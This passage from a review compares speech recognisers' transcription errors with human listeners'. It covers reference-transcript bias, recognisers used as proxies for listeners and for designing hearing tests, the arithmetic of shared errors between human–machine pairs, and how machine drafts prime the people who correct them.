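Research on speech recognisers in use rarely compares their errors with those people make on the same recordings. Most studies check a recogniser's output against a transcript written by a person, who often could replay the recording or knew the conversation. Because this transcript is treated as correct, the studies show that the machine failed but not that another person would have understood the same audio.

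This matters less when a recording contains no speech, because any words in the transcript are wrong whatever a listener might have written. But a listener might also have failed on the band rehearsal or on some of the children's syllables. Listeners might also have made more errors for some of the groups in the Pacific Northwest study, since people have trouble with unfamiliar accents too.

Whether people do better than speech recognisers on the same test has depended on the recogniser. In *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing*, people identified number plates in damaged radio recordings better than Google's recogniser in every condition. But a system based on Whisper did better than people on one type of radio encoding when the bursts of damage were short.

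The simplest way to add a human baseline is to have a second person transcribe some of the recordings. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) did this for 100 clips and found that two people disagreed only modestly less than a person and the recogniser did.

A second person who checks a reference transcript must work from the sound alone. In *PAREDA* (Jin, Srirag and Joshi, 2026), people made the reference transcripts by correcting the output of CrisperWhisper, one of the recognisers under test. CrisperWhisper then had the lowest error rate on ordinary recordings. It may have been the most accurate, but any of its mistakes that the editors overlooked counted as correct. A second editor differed from the first on only 2.8% of words, but this figure may be misleading if both started from the same draft.

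A full comparison would need several listeners who know the accent, hear exactly what the recogniser receives and can mark words they cannot make out. To study group differences, researchers would also need listeners from each group. The reference transcript should come from better evidence than the test recording, such as audio from a microphone close to each speaker. Forensic tests would therefore need staged conversations, because real covert recordings have no such transcript.

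The recordings should be a random sample, since a set chosen for the machine's failures will make people look better by comparison. The sample need not be large, even for rare errors. At Whisper's 2023 rate of 1.4%, about six of 430 random segments would contain invented text. If a listener transcribed the same segments and invented nothing, a difference of six to none would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. The segments would last about 80 minutes in all, though transcribing them would take the listener much longer.

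## Machines as stand-in listeners and as partners to people

Listening tests are slow and expensive, so engineers often run a speech recogniser on their recordings instead of recruiting people. The recogniser is a good stand-in only if it has trouble with the same recordings as listeners. But a transcriber who wants a second opinion needs a recogniser that gets different words wrong than the transcriber does. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) points out the same conflict in vision, where a machine that models the brain should work as people do, but one that advises people should be as independent of their judgement as possible.

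### Recognisers in place of listeners

Speech enhancement software removes noise from recordings, and researchers commonly judge the result by a recogniser's word error rate. To test how well recognisers predict what people understand, de Oliveira and colleagues had 20 people transcribe recordings of about 11 seconds each. There were seven conditions, which were clean speech, noisy speech, and noisy speech processed by each of five enhancement systems. Seven recognisers transcribed the same material. The table shows word accuracy, which is 100% minus the word error rate, with negative values set to zero. The last column compares each recogniser's ranking of the seven conditions with the listeners' ranking.

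| Observer | Clean | Noisy | Enhanced, worst to best system | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1% | 85.6% | 69.0–81.2% | – |
| QuartzNet | 94.6% | 58.2% | 59.7–72.7% | 0.43 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 96.1% | 70.2% | 68.5–81.1% | 0.64 |
| Whisper Base, English only | 97.0% | 85.9% | 68.7–82.1% | 1.00 |
| Whisper Base, multilingual | 97.4% | 85.4% | 64.4–83.0% | 1.00 |
| Distil-Whisper Large v3 | 98.1% | 93.4% | 73.5–89.4% | 0.96 |
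| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 98.1% | 94.1% | 77.9–91.4% | 1.00 |
| Parakeet | 97.0% | 95.0% | 73.4–89.8% | 1.00 |

All five enhancement systems made the speech harder for people to understand. The three recognisers at the bottom of the table beat people in every condition, but they ranked the conditions in the same or nearly the same order as people did. Two simpler recognisers did better on enhanced speech than on the noisy originals, QuartzNet with all five systems and wav2vec 2.0 with four. An engineer who relied on either would have wrongly concluded that enhancement helps listeners.

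Similar accuracy is therefore a poor reason to choose a stand-in. On enhanced speech, wav2vec 2.0's accuracy was within two percentage points of people's for every enhancement system. The model was misleading only because noise affected it much more than it affected people, which made the enhanced versions look like an improvement.

De Oliveira and colleagues suggest that Whisper and Parakeet were trained on plenty of noisy speech but not on the distortions that enhancement leaves behind. Removing the noise therefore helped them little, and the distortions hurt their accuracy a lot. Whisper Base is much smaller than the large Whisper models, but its accuracy tracked human accuracy as well as theirs did, so the training data probably matters more than size. The perfect rank correlations are less certain than they look, because they rest on seven conditions with about 60 human transcripts each.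 Two of the enhancement systems differed by only 0.6 points in human accuracy, and another group of listeners could easily have reversed their order.

Setting negative accuracies to zero raised the correlation between people and the English-only Whisper Base model across recordings from 0.32 to 0.82. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation gives most weight to the points farthest from the average. If Whisper gets stuck in a loop and writes ten times as many words as the speaker said, its accuracy falls to −800% or lower, while people may have got 70% of the same recording right. With negative values set to zero, a looping transcript counts the same as any other complete failure. A correlation based only on ranks was 0.78 either way, which confirms that a few extreme scores had caused the low Pearson correlation.

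Setting negative values to zero makes sense when estimating how hard a recording is for people, because they don't write the same phrase 50 times. It would be wrong in a test of whether Whisper is fit for use, because it hides Whisper's repetition loops.

A recogniser that tracks how many words people understand may still be a poor gauge of sound quality. Noise lowered people's accuracy by 9.5 points but Parakeet's by only two, so Parakeet's score barely reflects noise that a listener would find unpleasant. Standard measures of quality also did not match the word scores. POLQA, a program that predicts how listeners would rate a recording from 1 to 5, gave the noisy speech 1.86 and the enhanced speech between 2.37 and 2.79. The system that scored best on another quality measure produced the speech that people understood least. Developers therefore need separate tests of quality and intelligibility.

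Recognisers used as stand-in listeners also need a transcript of what the speaker really said. When de Oliveira and colleagues used each recogniser's own transcript of the clean recording as the answer key, accuracy rose by roughly two points, because the key contained some of the recogniser's mistakes.

### Hearing tests built with a recogniser

A recogniser used to design a hearing test must resemble the listener more closely, because an audiologist may want to know which sounds a patient confuses. In Bleeck (2025), *Advancing Hearing Assessment*, a recogniser stands in for a person with age-related hearing loss. A filter weakens the high frequencies, a program adds noise, and the recogniser transcribes single words. Its most common substitution was "f" for "s", which is plausible because "s" depends on high frequencies. Bleeck used such confusions to choose 200 word pairs for a test in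 which the patient hears one word from a pair and picks which of the two it was.

The test distinguished simulated listeners with normal hearing from those with hearing loss. This is weak evidence, because their answers came from the same kind of model that had selected the words. Bleeck calls validation with real people an indispensable next step.

*The Simulated Phoneme Speech Test (SimPhon Speech Test)* (Bleeck, 2025) describes a shorter version with 25 pairs, such as "sealing" and "feeling". The recogniser and filter reduced more than 55,000 candidate pairs to about 140. Bleeck, who has normal hearing, then listened to these through a simulation of hearing loss and kept 58. No patient had taken the test. Even in simulation, seven of the final 25 pairs were useless for telling the two groups apart. For variety, the selection program allowed at most three pairs for each type of confusion,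 so it had to include some weak ones.

The recogniser's mistakes were also least human-like with simulated hearing loss, where realism matters most for the test. With simulated normal hearing, it confused "t" with "d" and "b" with "p", as people do in noise. With simulated hearing loss, it often replaced "t" or "d" with the vowel in "go". Bleeck acknowledges that this may come from the recogniser rather than reflect what a patient would experience. Comparing its confusions with those of patients who hear the same recordings would settle the question.

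Other researchers have tested recognisers on real patients, but in a different role, transcribing or scoring the patients' answers. Fatehifar, Munro and colleagues (2025), in *Digits-In-Noise Hearing Test Using Text-to-Speech and Automatic Speech Recognition*, had a synthetic voice read digits in noise and a recogniser transcribe the spoken answers. They compared the results with those of a keyboard version and an independent test. *Automating Speech Audiometry in Quiet and in Noise* compares how a recogniser and hearing professionals score the answers of people with and without hearing loss.

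In these tests the patient does the listening, and the recogniser should make no errors. A recogniser that relies heavily on context could be a bad choice, because it might turn a patient's wrong answer into the expected word and hide the hearing loss. Good results in this role are not evidence that a recogniser can replace the patient.

### How many errors a pair shares

For a partner, the important number is how often both observers are wrong, since neither can then correct the other. This share follows from error consistency (κ) when the two are equally accurate. Let e be each observer's error rate and b the share of items that both get wrong. Each observer is then the only one wrong on e − b of the items, so the two differ on 2(e − b). If their errors were unrelated, they would differ on 2e(1 − e). κ is 1 minus the ratio of these two shares:

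κ = 1 − (e − b) / (e(1 − e))

Solving for b gives

b = e² + κe(1 − e)

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from related errors. With an error rate of 0.3 and a κ of 0.38, as in one of the invented pairs used earlier to explain κ, b is 0.09 + 0.38 × 0.21, or about 0.17. With the same error rate and a κ of 0.10, b is about 0.11. At least one member of the second pair is therefore right on 89% of items, compared with 83% for the first pair.

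A right answer is useful only if someone can recognise it. The table shows what happens when a third person has to choose between the two answers in cases where only one is right.

| κ | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | Accuracy if the choice is random | Accuracy if the choice is right three times in four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 57% | 26% | 17% | 70% | 76.5% |
| 0.10 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 70% | 79.5% |

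Choosing at random when the two observers disagree leaves the pair exactly as accurate as either observer alone, whatever the value of κ. Different errors help only if the choice is better than chance, and they do harm if it is worse, because there are more disagreements to settle wrongly. Even a poor judge can use a disagreement as a warning that at least one answer is wrong. The most dangerous items are those on which both observers give the same wrong answer, since there is no disagreement to signal the error.

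### Combining labels for noisy photographs

Steyvers and colleagues tested whether confidence could settle such disagreements. They distorted 1,200 photographs with four levels of noise and collected 28,997 answers from 145 people, who chose one of 16 categories and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image classifiers labelled the same pictures. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to other photographs to estimate how much weight to give each person and classifier, and used it to combine one person's answer with one classifier's.

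The model estimated that confidence had a correlation of only about 0.4 between a person and a classifier, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two classifiers. These figures describe underlying confidence in each label and are not values of κ, but a higher figure similarly means that two observers have less to offer each other as a team, because they tend to be sure and unsure about the same pictures.

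The table shows the accuracy of the person–classifier pairs, averaged over the five classifiers. The last row includes a correction for the habitual errors of both the person and the classifier, such as overusing a category.

| Information used | Lightest noise | Heaviest noise |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 89.5% | 63.6% |
| Labels and human confidence | 90.3% | 68.6% |
| Labels and machine confidence | 92.5% | 70.7% |
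| Labels and both kinds of confidence | 92.7% | 72.2% |
| All of these and a correction for habitual errors | 93.3% | 74.8% |

Confidence helped most on the noisiest pictures, where disagreements are presumably most common. Machine confidence helped more than human confidence, but the comparison is uneven because each classifier gave a probability for each of the 16 categories, while each person gave only one rating.

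A person paired with a classifier outperformed both two people and two classifiers only when the person and the classifier were fairly close in accuracy. AlexNet, the weakest classifier, was sometimes a worse partner for a person than another person was. But when the accuracies were close enough, a classifier that was less accurate than people could still help a person more than a second person could, because its errors were more independent of the person's.

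This standard differs from the one in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, which is whether the team beats both the person and the machine working alone. According to that review, many studies show only that people improve when a more accurate machine advises them. Those people could do as well by always following the machine, so the result gives no reason to keep a person involved.

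In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same photographs with a simpler method that can combine judgments from any number of observers. On the noisiest pictures, where most of the classifiers beat people, adding a person to one or two classifiers always raised accuracy. But the teams with a person did just as well when the method ignored confidence. Yáñez and colleagues explain that the classifiers gave high probabilities too readily for their confidence to be informative. The conflict with the earlier result suggests that the value of confidence depends on how a method uses it.

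Confidence did matter in their second task, in which neuroscientists and three language models had to distinguish a study's real abstract from a version with altered results. Adding a person always helped when the method used confidence, but not always when the method ignored it. Yáñez and colleagues had avoided the strongest language models, because a team cannot improve on a partner that is never wrong. The same limit may now apply to many distorted photographs, because models newer than the five classifiers beat people by wide margins on some distortions. Chat models' stated confidence is also often high when their answers are wrong, so a team that relied on it would often choose the wrong answer.

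### People who correct machine transcripts

In the photograph studies, people answered without seeing the machine's label, and a formula determined the final choice. Transcribers, by contrast, usually correct a recogniser's draft as they listen. *A Recorded Debating Dataset* (2017) reports that starting from a draft can halve transcription time but can introduce bias if the transcriber is not conscientious.

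Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested this under time pressure. Twenty groups of three people corrected live captions for a ten-minute science video. Every group improved the captions, and the average word error rate fell from 9.3% to 6.2%. But two thirds of the errors remained, even though the speaker was a professional with clear pronunciation. Correcting the captions also took so much attention that the editors answered an average of 4 questions about the video correctly, compared with 5.5 for people who only watched it.

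Kuhn and colleagues cite earlier research that found correcting an automatic transcript more efficient than typing from scratch only when the error rate is below 30%. The best automatic transcript of the Melbourne band rehearsal missed half the words, so starting from it would probably have saved a transcriber no time.

### How a draft can mislead its checker

A more serious objection to this way of working is that a fluent but wrong draft can change what the checker hears. In *Written evidence (POL0002)*, submitted to a House of Lords committee, Harrington describes an experiment in which people had to correct a recogniser's transcript and left many errors in place. In one case the speaker said "But yeah, no" and the recogniser wrote "Yeah I know", which turns a denial into an admission. Only 40% of participants corrected it.

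When the sound is unclear, listeners rely more on what they expect, and the words they read supply that expectation. Psychologists call this effect priming. *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming* (Fraser and Kinoshita, 2021) reports that a 2011 experiment with material from a real trial showed that this happens even when people listen carefully.

In experiments reported in *Top-Down Influences of Written Text on Perceived Clarity of Degraded Speech*, people rated degraded speech as clearest after reading matching text, less clear after reading text that matched only some of the sounds, and least clear after reading text that did not match. A wrong word can therefore make a recording seem clearer if it shares some of the sounds.

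In their study of automatic transcription for the police, Harrington and colleagues found that 32.4% of substitutions changed the meaning but still made sense in context, and 63.4% of those sounded like the correct word. They expect these errors to be the hardest to spot. An obvious non-word such as "nime" is much safer in a draft because a reader is more likely to notice it.

Priming also reduces the benefit of pairing a recogniser with a person who makes different errors. A checker who would have heard the phrase correctly but accepts the draft's version shares the recogniser's mistake. If this raised κ from 0.10 to 0.38 in the earlier example, the share of items that both get wrong would rise from 11% to 17%. Estimates based on κ from separate tests will therefore overstate how many of a recogniser's errors a person will catch when correcting its draft.

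A machine draft can influence the corrected transcript even when annotators work carefully on fairly clear speech. In *InterView-C* (Schrottenbacher, Hammerla and colleagues, 2026), five annotators corrected drafts of German survey interviews and changed about 9% of the words. When the researchers scored recognisers against the corrected text, the draft had a lower word error rate than WhisperX, another recogniser, because the annotators had kept the draft's word forms. WhisperX did better on measures based on characters and on meaning. Much of this influence may be harmless, since a different form of a word often leaves the meaning intact. The objection is strongest for indistinct recordings, where the checker can hear little to compare with the text.

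Marking the doubtful words might help, but only if the marks are reliable. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, which includes a study with 36 participants, found that recognisers' confidence scores were related to accuracy but often missed errors or flagged correct words. Readers may then be even more likely to trust an error that is left unmarked. Scores were more useful in a face recognition experiment summarised in the *APPS Conference 2025 Programme* (2025) from SIPR, a Scottish policing research institute. People checked a system's decisions about pairs of faces. Those who saw only "match" or "mismatch" tended to be overconfident about borderline pairs, while those who saw a similarity score used it well.

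Having the person transcribe first is safer. For *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026), a collection of accented English telephone speech, professional annotators worked without any automatic draft. A recogniser then processed the same recordings, and a program flagged segments where the recogniser's output differed from the human transcript by at least four words and the recogniser's confidence was high enough. About 10% of segments went back for review. The person's errors and the recogniser's stay independent until the comparison, so the disagreements are informative. To avoid priming reviewers, the program could mark a segment without showing the recogniser's wording.

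This method gives up the time saved by starting from a draft, and its four-word threshold would miss a single wrong drug name or a missing "not". It also cannot detect identical errors by the person and the recogniser. Forensic experts reduce that risk by having more than one person work on a recording, at first without information about the case. According to Harrington, an indistinct recording can take them 60 to 100 times its own length to transcribe, so few users of automatic transcription would have time to work this way throughout. They could reserve it for the passages on which a decision depends.
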